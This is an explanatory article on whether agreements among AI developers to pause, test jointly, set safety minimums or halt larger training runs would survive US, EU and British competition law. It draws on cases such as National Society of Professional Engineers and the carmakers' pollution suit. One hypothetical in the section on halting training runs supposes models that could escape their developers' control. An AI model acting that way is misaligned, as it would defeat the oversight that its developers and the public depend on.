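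Defendants can also cite *NCAA*. Although the Court warned about output limits, it applied the rule of reason to the television plan because colleges cannot offer a football season without agreeing on matters such as the size of the field and the number of players. The colleges still lost because they did not need the broadcast limits to make the sport possible.

These decisions are difficult to apply to an agreement only to pause work, because the composers and the colleges had cooperated to create something they could sell, which developers would not do by pausing. The developers could claim that customers would trust AI more after a pause, but a court might see that as a hope for more demand rather than a new product.

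Developers could instead argue that courts should not condemn an unfamiliar arrangement outright. No court has ruled on a pause that begins when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities and ends when its developer has fixed the problem. Felstead thinks a court might treat such a pause more charitably because the risks are catastrophic and fall largely on people outside any transaction. But the Supreme Court rejected a similar appeal to novelty in *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), where doctors had agreed on maximum fees. It held that the per se rule does not need a fresh justification for every industry new to antitrust litigation. Developers would therefore have to show that the restraint itself is unfamiliar, not just the AI industry.

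### Limits that support a joint project

A more promising argument relies on the ancillary restraints doctrine. An ancillary restraint is a limit on competition that is reasonably necessary to a lawful joint project. Courts judge it under the rule of reason even if they would condemn it on its own. In *Polk Bros. v. Forest City Enterprises* (1985), which Felstead cites, two retailers planned to share a building and promised not to sell each other's main products there. Judge Frank Easterbrook wrote that the rule of reason is the norm when "cooperation contributes to productivity through integration of efforts."

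The Ninth Circuit applied the doctrine in *Aya Healthcare v. AMN Healthcare* (2021). Two agencies supplied traveling nurses to hospitals. One worked as a subcontractor for the other and had promised not to recruit its employees. The court applied the rule of reason because the promise helped the agencies supply nurses together.

Suppose two developers build a laboratory to test unreleased models. Each promises not to use the other's confidential results to improve its own products, and not to release a model while the laboratory is testing it. A court could find both promises reasonably necessary, because without them the developers might refuse to share their models, or the results might arrive too late to be useful. A promise not to train larger models for a year would not help the laboratory test models, so the developers could not defend it as ancillary.

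A commitment in OpenAI's charter would test this doctrine. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" comes close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can outperform people at most economically valuable work, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project." Felstead points out that OpenAI can stop competing on its own, but that its rival would presumably have to agree to the assistance. If OpenAI contributed engineers and computing power to a real joint effort, it could argue that its promise to stop competing was ancillary to that effort. If it contributed little, the arrangement would look like an agreement to leave the market to a rival.

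### Whether AI engineers could act as a profession

Cullen O'Keefe (2021), in *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation*, a working paper from the Institute for Law and AI, proposes another route to the rule of reason. He imagines an ethical rule, issued by a professional body of AI engineers, that forbids its members to build unsafe AI. The Supreme Court has allowed some rules of this kind a more sympathetic hearing than it gives ordinary business agreements. O'Keefe draws three conditions from those cases:

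- A professional body must issue the rule.
- The rule must not directly affect price or the level of output.
- The rule must try to correct a market failure, such as customers' inability to judge what they are buying.

O'Keefe's main authority is *California Dental Association v. FTC* (1999). The association's code of ethics restricted advertisements that promised low prices. The FTC had condemned the restrictions after a quick look, but the Supreme Court held that they needed a fuller inquiry. Patients know much less than dentists about the quality of treatment, so limits on misleading advertisements might plausibly have helped competition or had no effect on it. O'Keefe argues that AI engineers similarly know much more than their customers about whether a system is safe.

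O'Keefe also compares his proposed rule to medical ethics. The American Medical Association had told doctors not to associate professionally with practitioners whose methods lacked a scientific basis, and it applied this rule to chiropractors. In *Wilk v. American Medical Association* (1983), the Seventh Circuit held that the rule of reason governed the chiropractors' boycott claim. The association still lost under that test at a second trial, and the Seventh Circuit upheld the result in 1990. The dentists in *California Dental*, however, won when their case returned to the Ninth Circuit. O'Keefe claims only that there is a "colorable" argument for the more favorable test, not that the engineers would win.

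O'Keefe and Felstead reach different conclusions partly because they consider different promises. O'Keefe discusses individual engineers who refuse to build a defective product, while Felstead discusses competing companies that commit to stop work. They also disagree about output. O'Keefe argues that the "level" of output means an amount greater than zero, and that refusing to make a product does not fix its price for the producers' benefit. This argument is unconvincing when a few companies dominate a market, because they can benefit from withholding a better product if they save the cost of training it and customers keep paying for the old one.

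The professional route also works poorly for a pact among developers. O'Keefe reports that no plaintiff has challenged an engineering ethics rule under antitrust law since the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on competitive bidding. But the safety opinions he cites mostly concern individual assignments. In one, the ethics board of the National Society of Professional Engineers decided that a computer engineer could not write software to understate the pollution from power generators. An ethics rule forbidding members to train models above a certain size would affect competition far more. If executives of the four companies drafted it, a court would probably treat it as an agreement among the companies.

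### The carmakers' agreement on pollution controls

The closest American precedent for an antitrust case against an agreement to slow a technology is *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Association*. On January 10, 1969, the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It alleged that they had conspired to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls, and in buying patents on that equipment from others.

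The carmakers had signed a cross-licensing agreement in 1955. They agreed to exchange technical data on pollution controls and, through a joint committee, not to publish their results or offer a finished device to the public without unanimous consent, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1973). The federal government had encouraged the companies to work together on pollution. But the Justice Department alleged that they had used this cooperation to delay controls, as Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy* reported. One device, which fed unburned gasoline from the crankcase back into the engine, cost the buyer only $5 to $10. The department claimed the companies could have installed it nationwide a year earlier than they did.

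A confidential Justice Department memorandum describes evidence from the grand jury investigation that preceded the suit. It appears in the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works' *Decision of the Administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency Regarding Suspension* (1973), a volume of hearings on car emissions. In March 1964 the trade association announced a goal of fitting exhaust controls to 1967 models sold in California. According to the memorandum, Ford was already preparing to fit them to 1966 models. An internal document recommended that the 1967 goal "remain our public posture."

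Chrysler had a cheaper system based on engine changes, and Los Angeles County had decided to buy Chryslers wherever possible to show its appreciation. Ford's president complained in a handwritten note that Chrysler was getting the favorable publicity "while giving up nothing." California was testing exhaust devices, and approval of two would make controls compulsory on 1966 models. In August 1964 the carmakers announced that they would meet the earlier date after all. The Justice Department said they did so only because companies outside the industry had developed similar devices.

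The carmakers denied wrongdoing, and no court decided whether they had broken the law. The grand jury sat for 18 months without issuing an indictment. The civil suit ended in October 1969 with a consent decree, a settlement that a judge approves and can enforce. Cities, counties and states objected because they wanted a trial or an admission of liability to support their own claims for treble damages. The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California approved the settlement anyway, noting that the defendants would not settle if they had to admit liability. The Supreme Court affirmed in 1970 without giving reasons.

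Later lawsuits also left the question open. States and cities whose damages claims had been rejected by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit sought an order requiring the carmakers to fit pollution controls to older cars. The trial judge assumed that the companies had made "some agreement to delay" installation, but dismissed the claims because the order would clean the air rather than restore competition. He also noted that the cross-licensing agreement was not illegal in itself. The Ninth Circuit affirmed the dismissal on the issue of remedy alone in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* (1976).

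The case therefore shows that the Justice Department was willing to challenge an agreement to slow a technology, but it does not establish that such an agreement is illegal per se. Developers could also point out that the carmakers allegedly delayed equipment that protected the public, whereas an AI pause would delay a product that might endanger it. That difference makes the developers more sympathetic, but the restraint takes the same form, because in both cases competitors agree not to get ahead of one another.

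The original decree forbade the carmakers to share confidential information about their emission technology, according to a summary of *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States, Inc.* (1981). The U.S. District Court for the Central District of California's *Modified Final Judgment* (1982) allowed otherwise lawful joint research but still barred any agreement to delay installing emission devices or to restrict a company's own decision about when to install them. The judgment expired after five years. A similar rule for AI would let developers study a danger together as long as each decided for itself when to release its models.

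### Proving harm to innovation when prices have not risen

Even if a pact to slow AI left prices unchanged, plaintiffs under the rule of reason could argue that customers were getting less for their money. Suppose a subscriber pays $20 a month for a model that completes 100 tasks, and competition would have produced one that completes 125 for the same price. The subscriber is paying 20 cents a task instead of 16, so the pact has raised the effective price by 25%.

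It is hard to prove that the better model would have existed. The automobile memorandum suggests evidence that could help. Ford's preparations for 1966 showed that it could move faster than the industry's public schedule, and the county's preference for Chryslers showed that at least one large customer would favor the company that moved first. Outside inventors' devices also made it harder to claim that the technology was impossible. In an AI case, the equivalents might be a finished model that a developer withheld, customers who had asked for it, and a similar model from a company outside the pact.

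Plaintiffs could also show that the pact weakened the incentive to invest. Justice Department lawyers argued in a memorandum that the cross-licensing agreement had freed each carmaker from the fear that a competitor would develop an exclusive device that regulators might then require. But the memorandum also quotes a chemical company's 1962 report that offers an innocent explanation for low investment. According to the report, a carmaker could not justify much research because a competitor might find a less effective but cheaper solution. If each company had its own reason to spend little, the agreement may have caused less delay than the government believed.

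European regulators have punished a restraint on innovation without any evidence of price fixing. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler on cleaning diesel exhaust. The companies had the technology to clean emissions better than the law required, but they agreed not to compete by using it. Daimler avoided a fine because it had revealed the agreement. The decision does not bind American courts, but a plaintiff could use it as a model for showing that competition on technical quality matters in itself.

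### Sharing test results

The easiest pact to defend is one in which developers test each other's models and exchange the results, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, without promising to change or delay anything. Courts would almost certainly apply the rule of reason to it. In *United States v. United States Gypsum* (1978), the Supreme Court said that exchanges of information among competitors can make markets more efficient and are not illegal per se. Felstead expects that most joint testing would survive a challenge.

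A plaintiff would look for commercial information in the test reports. A rival can learn from an unreleased model's results how good the model is and roughly when it will be ready. If two developers learn that neither will have a better model before spring, both can compete less hard. The defendants could reduce this risk by giving the reports only to safety staff and removing release dates and pricing plans. They could also limit testing to models already on the market, as OpenAI and Anthropic did, but they would then find dangers only after customers had started using the models.

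Companies outside the group might instead claim a concerted refusal to deal. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave a consortium of more than 40 companies exclusive access to its Mythos Preview model so that they could find and fix security flaws. Madhavi Singh argues in *ProMarket* that excluding smaller rivals could be a concerted refusal to deal and might even be illegal per se. Members such as Google could secure their products first, leaving competitors' products more exposed once the model became public.

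The competitive concern is real, but the per se argument is weak unless the members agreed among themselves to keep rivals out. A company can generally choose its own customers, and Singh identifies no agreement among the members that took that choice away from Anthropic. Even with such an agreement, a plaintiff would have to meet the test in *Northwest Wholesale*, perhaps by showing that a browser or security company could not compete without the model.

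Developers also share information to protect their businesses. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies exchange information through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry nonprofit, to detect attempts to copy their models. This is only an exchange of information, but if the companies used it to decide together which customers to cut off, those customers could allege a boycott.

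### A common minimum safety test before release

Suppose the developers agree to run the same tests for dangerous cyberattack abilities and not to release any model until it passes them. Unlike an agreement only to exchange results, this pact restricts what each company may sell. Plaintiffs could quote *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988), in which the Supreme Court described a product standard as "implicitly an agreement not to manufacture, distribute, or purchase certain types of products."

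They would also examine who benefits from the test. If it cost $10 million to run, Google could afford it more easily than a start-up could. A requirement that the developer be able to switch off every copy of its model would exclude any company that lets customers download the model and run it themselves. Either rule might have a safety rationale but could also protect large companies from competition.

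The developers could answer with another part of *Allied Tube*, where the Court recognized that safety standards can help competition if they rest on expert judgment and a fair process. The Court noted that this was why most lower courts had applied the rule of reason to private product standards. O'Keefe's argument about customers' limited knowledge also helps the developers, because a business cannot easily judge whether an AI system will leak its data or attack its network, and a common test would let the business compare products.

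A court would probably apply the rule of reason if the test set only a minimum, because each developer could still build a safer or more capable model and release it as soon as it passed. The pact would be much harder to defend if the developers also agreed not to exceed the minimum, or to wait for one another after passing. They would then be restricting competition much as the carmakers allegedly did.

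### A ban on help with biological weapons

A ban on one narrow capability is more clearly a limit on what developers supply, because they promise that none of their models will offer it. A plaintiff could therefore argue that the per se rule applies. The most credible plaintiff would be a legitimate customer, such as a vaccine company whose researchers need detailed answers about dangerous viruses. If every leading developer refused to give those answers under a common policy, the company could not turn to a competing developer for them.

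The developers would reply that the ban removes only a small, mostly unlawful use of a product they otherwise continue to sell without limit. Knowingly helping someone develop a biological weapon is already a federal crime, so competition for that business has no legitimate value. The ban could also increase demand from ordinary customers, who would not want to be associated with a system that criminals used to make weapons. It also fits O'Keefe's reasoning about output better than a general pause does, because the developers would gain little by withholding a service that few customers could lawfully buy.

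Much would depend on the wording of the ban. The developers could defend a rule against step-by-step instructions for making a pathogen more contagious, especially if approved laboratories could still get the help they needed. They would have a weaker case for a ban on all advanced biology models, which would eliminate competition in drug research. If one developer agreed to leave biology to another in exchange for cybersecurity customers, they would be dividing markets, which is a standard per se violation.

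The rule of reason is the more likely test for a narrow ban that applies equally to every member, although no decision settles the point. Under that test, the plaintiff would have trouble proving substantial harm at the first step. The first step matters because the developers might lose at the second, where a court may refuse to count the ban's main benefit since it goes to the public rather than to customers.

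### A halt to all larger training runs

Finally, suppose the four developers agree that for one year none will train a model with more computing power than its largest existing model used. They would be limiting research across their whole business, and no joint product would depend on the promise. A plaintiff would call this a naked output restriction and have a strong case for the per se rule.

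The developers would argue that a training run is an input, not a product. They could still improve existing models by other methods, cut prices and serve as many customers as they liked. If those other methods produced most of the recent progress, the halt might leave room for vigorous competition. But this defense would undermine the developers' public claim that the pact significantly reduces the danger, because a halt that does not slow the arrival of more capable models would do little for safety.

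Developers could strengthen their case by connecting the halt to a specific danger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme in which a developer stops work on a model that fails a test for dangerous capabilities, and the others then stop work on similar models. Work resumes when the developers meet agreed safety thresholds. Felstead still sees a considerable risk of per se treatment if the developers contract with one another to do this. He finds the scheme easier to defend if each contracts separately with an independent auditor, but one company's failed test would still stop another company's work.

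A short halt could also be ancillary to a joint investigation. If a test revealed that models above a certain size could escape their developers' control, the companies might need to stop similar runs for a few weeks while their engineers looked for the cause. They would have to explain why each halted run was relevant and why the investigation could not proceed without stopping it. A one-year limit on every larger model would be hard to justify this way, especially if the engineers finished in a month and the limit stayed in place.

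## Whether safety can justify a restraint on competition

Developers who persuade a court to use the rule of reason must still show, at its second step, that their pact helps competition. But their reason for the pact would be that racing to build more capable models is dangerous. The plaintiffs in *Buist* call the alleged slowdown a pact to shortchange paying customers, according to Euronews' *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). The natural answer is that a slowdown protects those customers and everyone else. The Supreme Court rejected a similar answer in a 1978 case about engineers' fees.

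### The engineers' ban on competitive bids

In 1964 the National Society of Professional Engineers adopted an ethical rule that forbade members to bid against one another for work. The society's ethics board applied the rule to any price information that would let a client compare engineers. Clients had to choose an engineer by background and reputation and discuss the fee afterward. If a client insisted on seeing a price first, the engineer had to withdraw. The society grew to 69,000 members, about 12,000 of them consulting engineers. The Justice Department sued in 1972 to end the ban.

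The society admitted the ban and defended it as a safety measure. It argued that engineers who competed on price would do hasty work, because a wasteful design takes less effort than an efficient one, and that poor engineering could endanger the public. The argument made some economic sense. Engineering fees were about 5 percent of construction costs, but engineers' choices determined 50 to 80 percent of those costs. A client who saved a tenth of the fee would save only 0.5 percent of construction costs, and a bad design could easily cost more than that.

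The trial judge rejected the defense without deciding whether bidding would have these effects. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), agreed that he did not need to. Justice Stevens called the society's defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." Under the rule of reason, he wrote, courts consider whether an agreement promotes or suppresses competition, and they cannot accept a defense "based on the assumption that competition itself is unreasonable." Congress had already decided that competition gives buyers better products as well as lower prices, and Stevens included safety among the qualities that improve when buyers can choose.

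Stevens also refused to make an exception for dangerous work. Cars, drugs, food and aircraft parts can injure people if companies make them badly, so he thought an exception for hazardous products would be "tantamount to a repeal of the statute." This reasoning is a serious problem for AI developers because their most obvious defense is that their product is unusually dangerous.

The decision left some room for professional rules. Stevens accepted that ethical norms can regulate and promote competition, and the Court let the society ask the trial judge to allow a narrower rule against deceptively low bids. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Rehnquist, wanted to leave open whether a profession could defend some rules on grounds other than competition, but a majority did not join them.

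Individual engineers could still decline to bid (Quinn, 1980), but the society could not forbid others to bid. Congress could impose the same method of selection by law, and it had already done so for federal projects. The Brooks Act of 1972 makes federal agencies choose engineers by their qualifications (American Society of Civil Engineers, 2007). Similarly, each developer may refuse to release a dangerous model, and Congress may forbid all of them to release it, but neither power lets developers impose the limit on one another by agreement.

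Lawyers disagree about which test the Court applied. NSPE's *Engineering Ethics and Antitrust Law* (2025), an article in the society's own magazine, describes the Court as applying the per se rule, although Stevens discussed the defense under the rule of reason. The choice of test makes little difference to a safety defense, because under either one the trial judge did not have to hear evidence on how dangerous competition was. A judge in an AI case might therefore exclude expert testimony about catastrophic risk as irrelevant.

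Felstead doubts that a court would accept the argument that competition is too dangerous for the AI industry. One antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of specialists, goes further, saying that the engineers' case arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition at all. The expert adds that accepting one such benefit would invite claims for many others.

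### Dentists, defense lawyers and college athletes

The Supreme Court extended this reasoning to patient care in *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986). Insurers wanted to see patients' X-rays so they could refuse to pay for unnecessary treatment, and a group of dentists agreed to withhold them. The dentists called their group a "union," hoping to avoid antitrust law, but the label did not protect them because they were independent businesses.

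The dentists argued that insurers who relied on X-rays alone would misjudge what patients needed. The Court found no evidence for this and also rejected the argument in principle for assuming that customers who got the information they wanted would make dangerous choices. The dentists also claimed that the insurers' reviews violated state law on the practice of dentistry. The Court replied that the illegality of a practice "is not, in itself, a sufficient justification for collusion among competitors" to prevent it. Developers who agree not to help with biological weapons therefore could not rely on the criminal law alone, and would still have to show that their agreement did not unreasonably restrict legitimate business.

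In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the Supreme Court considered a more sympathetic cause. About 100 lawyers in Washington, D.C., regularly represented criminal defendants who could not afford to pay. In 1983 they agreed to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The Court assumed that the old fees were too low and that higher ones would give defendants better lawyers. It still found the boycott illegal per se, and wrote that its social justifications "do not make it any less unlawful."

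The Court repeated the point in *NCAA v. Alston*, a 2021 case about college athletes. The NCAA argued that its limits on athletes' education-related benefits deserved more lenient review because they served higher education. The Court held that anyone who wants special treatment for an industry should ask Congress. It noted that it had regularly refused such requests from defendants whose restraints supposedly served "uniquely important social objectives beyond enhancing competition."

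But the association could still argue that the limits helped define college sports as a product distinct from professional sports, Education Week (2021) reported, and developers could make a similar argument. If some viewers prefer to watch amateurs, keeping that distinction benefits competition by preserving their choice. The argument failed on the evidence. The trial judge had found that looser limits on education-related benefits would not blur the distinction or reduce demand, according to SCOTUSblog. The association could also have achieved any such benefit with much less restrictive rules, the law firm Faegre Drinker notes. A developer who argues that customers want safety would probably need similar evidence about what customers do.

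### Three cases that gave safety or social benefits a hearing

Lower courts have been more receptive to such arguments in a few cases. In *Neeld v. National Hockey League* (1979), a player who had lost an eye challenged a league rule that barred one-eyed players. The Ninth Circuit upheld the rule. It found that any effect on competition was slight and that the rule's main purpose was to protect Neeld and other players, since even a good mask would not protect an opponent on his blind side.

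In *Neeld*, which binds the court hearing *Buist*, the Ninth Circuit considered the safety of people other than the excluded player. But it did not allow a safety benefit to outweigh a substantial loss of competition; the teams still competed for every other player and for viewers. Developers could use *Neeld* to defend a rule that affects very few customers, such as a ban on detailed instructions for making a pathogen more contagious. It would be much less useful for defending a pact that keeps better models from every subscriber.

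In *Wilk v. American Medical Association*, the chiropractors' boycott case, the Seventh Circuit came closest to creating a safety defense. Its 1983 opinion let the association defend its boycott if it could prove all of the following:

- It had a genuine concern for scientific method in the care of doctors' own patients.
- The concern was objectively reasonable.
- The concern was the main motive for the boycott.
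- A measure less harmful to competition could not have met the concern adequately.

At the second trial, the judge accepted that the concern was genuine and had been the main motive. But she did not think the association had shown that the concern was reasonable throughout the boycott, partly because of evidence that chiropractors treated some back injuries well. The association had also not shown that a public education campaign would have been inadequate.

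AI developers might satisfy the first two requirements more easily than the doctors did, since many independent researchers share their concerns. The last requirement would be harder to meet if they had not first tried joint testing or published warnings. The defense is also a poor fit for catastrophic risk, because the 1983 opinion covered only concern for a doctor's own patients. The court expressly refused to accept a general concern for public health and safety as a justification.

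*United States v. Brown University* (1993) is more helpful on that point. The Ivy League universities and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had agreed to give financial aid only to students who needed it. They also compared their aid offers, so a student admitted to several would pay about the same at each. The Justice Department sued, the Ivy League universities settled, and MIT went to trial and lost. The trial judge gave no weight to MIT's claim that the agreement left more aid for poorer students.

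The Third Circuit ordered a fuller inquiry. It thought the agreement might have widened students' choices by making the universities affordable to more of them, and might have improved the education they offered by making classes more diverse. It distinguished the engineers' and dentists' cases, in which the restraints had denied customers a choice. The court also told the trial judge to look more closely at MIT's noneconomic justifications, but the parties settled before he could. The decision therefore allows defendants to argue social benefits alongside a gain in competition, but it does not show that social benefits alone can win a case.

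### Safety as a benefit to competition

After these decisions, a developer's lawyers would try to present safety as a benefit that the rule of reason already recognizes. Their simplest argument would be that a safe model is a better product, since a business will pay more for an AI agent that does not delete its files or leak its data. But a developer can build and advertise such an agent alone, so the lawyers would have to explain why it needs an agreement with its rivals. The argument is more persuasive for joint safety research, which can produce a method that no company would have found alone. It is weak for an agreement to slow development generally, because a customer who considers the new model unsafe can keep using the old one.

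Customer trust is a better reason for collective action, because an accident at one company can frighten customers away from all of them. Suppose four equally large developers would together lose $1 billion in sales for each serious accident that any of them caused. A developer that could prevent its own accident for $400 million would save only its $250 million share of the loss, so it would have no commercial reason to spend the money. All four would be better off if each promised to take the precaution. Customers would benefit too if they valued the assurance more than it cost them.

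A ban on help with biological weapons fits this reasoning because it would deprive ordinary customers of almost nothing. The developers would need evidence, such as customer surveys or sales lost after an earlier accident. To justify a general slowdown, they would have to make the stronger claim that customers would rather have every developer wait than choose for themselves whose new model to trust. Testimony from subscribers who had sued to get better models sooner would weaken that claim.

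Customers' lack of information can also justify some limits on competition. In a 1970 article about used cars, the economist George Akerlof explained how ignorance about quality can ruin a market. If buyers cannot tell a safe product from an unsafe one, they will pay the same for both, so the seller of the safe one cannot recover its extra cost and may stop offering it. The Supreme Court accepted a related concern in *California Dental*, the advertising case that O'Keefe uses to defend ethical rules for AI engineers.

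When customers lack information, the best remedy is usually to provide it. Developers who published comparable test results would be doing the opposite of the Indiana dentists, who withheld X-rays from insurers. A minimum standard goes further, but it may help where the results are too technical for customers to use. Neither a weapons ban nor a slowdown fits the argument that customers lack information well. A customer who uses a model to plan a vacation is not harmed by not knowing whether it could also help a terrorist, and a year's delay does not show anyone which models are safe.

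The most ambitious version of the safety argument is that the market might not survive without a pact. The colleges in the football broadcasting case could make a limited form of this argument, since a sport needs common rules. AI developers would have to predict that a disaster would destroy demand or lead governments to ban their products. American electric utilities had a similar fear after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and that year they founded an institute to set safety standards and inspect one another's reactors. But most utilities were local monopolies, so their cooperation did little to reduce competition.

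Of the four arguments, only this one supports a general slowdown, and it is also the closest to what the Supreme Court rejected in 1978. It depends on the claim that unrestrained competition will end in disaster. Price fixers have often made a similar claim about ruinous competition, which the Court rejected in *Socony-Vacuum*. Developers would have a better chance if they limited the pact to a specific danger and could show that an accident of that kind had already closed a market. Even then, the plaintiffs could answer at the third step that testing or a gradual release would have prevented the accident with less delay.

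### Harm to people outside the market

All these restatements leave out the main reason for an AI safety pact. If a model helped someone start a pandemic, most of the victims would be people who had never bought anything from its developer. Competition does little to protect them, because customers choose a model for its usefulness to themselves. Economists call this kind of harm to people outside a sale an externality. On this view, the engineers' case rests on the assumption that buyers will demand as much safety as society needs, which is false when other people bear the risk.

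The reply is a good criticism of the policy but a weaker way to distinguish the precedent. Most people who cross a bridge did not hire its engineer, and the society in the 1978 case claimed to be protecting them. Stevens also mentioned defective products that hurt "the public at large." Developers could argue that a bridge collapse is local and that building codes already regulate bridges, while an AI disaster could be global and little law governs it. Those differences are real, but they concern how much harm competition might do, which Stevens told courts not to consider.

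No Supreme Court decision allows a safety benefit to people outside a market to justify a substantial loss of competition within it. The court in *Neeld* considered the safety of other players because the rule barely affected competition, and the court in *Brown University* connected the social benefits to students' choices. In *Alston*, the colleges defended a restraint on athletes by citing benefits to viewers, who were in a different market. The athletes did not dispute that such benefits could count, so the Court did not decide the issue. The alleged benefit was in any case more consumer choice, not protection from physical harm.

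Judges might be reluctant to weigh such harm because the result can depend on a small probability that is hard to prove. Suppose a pact costs 100 million subscribers $50 each, or $5 billion in total, and reduces the chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. If it reduces that chance by one in 10,000, the expected benefit is $10 billion and the pact is worthwhile, but if the reduction is one in 50,000, the benefit is only $2 billion, less than the pact costs. Experts could hardly prove which figure is right, and the companies that stood to gain from less competition would be paying some of them.

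The history of safety rules gives judges another reason for caution. One of the Chamber of Commerce's experts warned of anticompetitive standards set "under color of safety justifications." In *Allied Tube*, the fire-code case, makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring claimed that plastic pipe was a fire hazard. They and their allies recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote the code and vote against a proposal to allow plastic pipe, which failed by four votes.

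Outsiders' safety could matter more when a court chooses a remedy. Judges ordinarily consider the public interest when deciding whether to grant an injunction. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court lifted limits on the Navy's use of sonar because it thought the public's interest in naval training outweighed the possible harm to whales. Developers could ask a judge not to order the immediate release of a dangerous model. The judge might answer that Congress had already defined the public interest as competition, but could still forbid the developers to enforce the pact while letting each decide when its own model was ready. The developers' request would not protect them from treble damages.

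### Limits on technical development under European law

European competition law gives developers more ways to argue that safety matters, although its basic prohibition is more explicit about technology. Article 101 of the *Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* prohibits agreements between companies that restrict competition, including those that "limit or control production, markets, technical development, or investment." An agreement restricts competition "by object" if it is so harmful by nature that regulators need not prove its effects. A promise not to train larger models would probably be a restriction by object.

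The European Commission took that approach in the 2021 case against Volkswagen, BMW and Daimler. The companies' diesel cars cleaned exhaust with a liquid called AdBlue, and a car with a larger tank could clean more exhaust between refills. For more than five years, the carmakers coordinated the size of the tanks and how far a car could travel before a refill. This removed their uncertainty about whether a rival would do better than the law required. The Commission reduced the fines by 20 percent because it had never before punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so AI developers could not expect the same reduction.

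The Commission also told the carmakers which parts of their cooperation were acceptable: standardizing the opening for refilling the tank, discussing quality standards for the liquid and jointly developing software to control the dose. The equivalents for AI would be a common format for reporting accidents or shared software for detecting misuse. As in the American carmakers' case, the companies could cooperate on tools but could not agree on how well each product would perform.

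### The exception in Article 101(3)

An agreement that restricts competition is still lawful in Europe if it meets the four conditions in Article 101(3):

1. It improves production or distribution, or promotes technical or economic progress.
2. Consumers get a fair share of the benefit.
3. Its restrictions are indispensable to that benefit.
4. It does not let the companies eliminate competition for a substantial part of the products.

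Companies judge for themselves whether they meet these conditions and have to prove it if someone challenges them. Even an agreement that is restrictive by object can qualify, unlike one that falls under the American per se rule.

The Commission's decision on washing machines, published in 2000, is the most useful precedent for a capability limit. Manufacturers with more than 95 percent of European sales agreed to stop making and importing the least energy-efficient machines, which some customers still wanted. The Commission approved the agreement. It estimated that the environmental benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost of the more efficient machines, and said those benefits would have been enough "even if no benefits accrued to individual purchasers." But buyers also recovered the extra cost through lower electricity bills, so the Commission did not have to rely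 on benefits to society alone.

In its 2023 guidelines on agreements between competitors, the Commission took a more cautious view of benefits to society. Companies may count them if the customers who bear the cost are part of the group that benefits, and if those customers' own share is large enough to compensate them. AI subscribers would be among the people a safety pact protected, but their share of the benefit may be too small. In the earlier example, 100 million subscribers are one-eightieth of a world population of 8 billion, so an equal share of the $10 billion benefit would be $125 million, far less than the $5 billion the pact would cost them.

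A narrow ban would also meet the other conditions more easily. The washing-machine makers continued to compete on price, design and reliability, and developers would also continue to compete if they all refused to help with biological weapons. If every leading developer stopped training larger models, they would stop competing on the feature that matters most to many customers. They would also have to show that the halt was indispensable even though the European Union's *AI Act* already requires the developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks.

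### Rules that serve a public purpose

European courts have a separate doctrine for rules that restrict competition to serve a legitimate public purpose. In *Wouters* (2002), the Court of Justice of the European Union upheld a Dutch bar association's ban on partnerships between lawyers and accountants. The ban restricted competition, but the Court accepted it because the bar could reasonably consider it necessary to protect lawyers' independence and clients' secrets. The Court applied the same approach to anti-doping rules in *Meca-Medina* (2006). These decisions come closer than any American case to letting a private body defend a restraint for reasons other than competition.

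The Court of Justice narrowed the *Wouters* doctrine in *European Superleague Company* (2023). A group of leading soccer clubs wanted to start a new competition, and the sport's governing bodies, FIFA and UEFA, claimed the power to approve it or punish the clubs and players who joined. The Court held that the doctrine does not apply to agreements that are harmful by object, which can be lawful only if they meet the four conditions in Article 101(3).

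After *Superleague*, developers could hardly use *Wouters* to defend a general slowdown. An ethical rule for AI engineers would have better prospects if an independent professional body wrote it, applied it through a fair process and limited it to specific dangers. The same rule would be harder to defend if the four largest developers wrote it and used it to keep a new company out of the market.

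### British guidance on climate agreements

British law has a similar prohibition and exception, but the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has gone further than the Commission in counting benefits to outsiders. The CMA's 2023 guidance on environmental agreements normally requires companies to show that customers in the affected market receive enough of the benefit. For agreements to fight climate change, however, companies may count the benefits to all British consumers. The CMA justified this by citing the exceptional scale and urgency of the threat.

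The same reasoning could apply to catastrophic AI risk, which also threatens people who never bought the product. But the guidance covers only environmental agreements. Britain has binding climate targets that help the CMA judge what counts as a benefit, but no equivalent target for AI safety. The CMA also promised not to fine companies that discuss an environmental agreement with it in advance and hear no objection, as long as they do not withhold relevant information. That promise does not bind the courts, so a customer could still sue.

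### What EU officials said in September 2026

European officials showed little sign of wanting to extend such treatment to AI developers. On September 17, 2026, the day before the *Buist* plaintiffs sued, the European Commission's competition chief, Teresa Ribera, spoke at a conference in New York. Law360 headlined its report "EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk." In a passage of the speech that the Commission published, she called antitrust enforcement "our first line of defence in keeping markets open," and added that it can come too late in digital markets, which therefore also need rules set in advance.

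RTP's *Bruxelas não pode ceder nas regras para gigantes tecnológicos e IA* (2026) reports that three days earlier, Ribera had argued that the EU must keep its rules for large technology companies and AI even if they cause conflict with other countries. These remarks do not determine whether any particular pact is legal, but they favor competition and public regulation over private coordination. In a March speech, she had said that "parliaments decide on political priorities and trade-offs," a view close to the U.S. Supreme Court's in the engineers' case.

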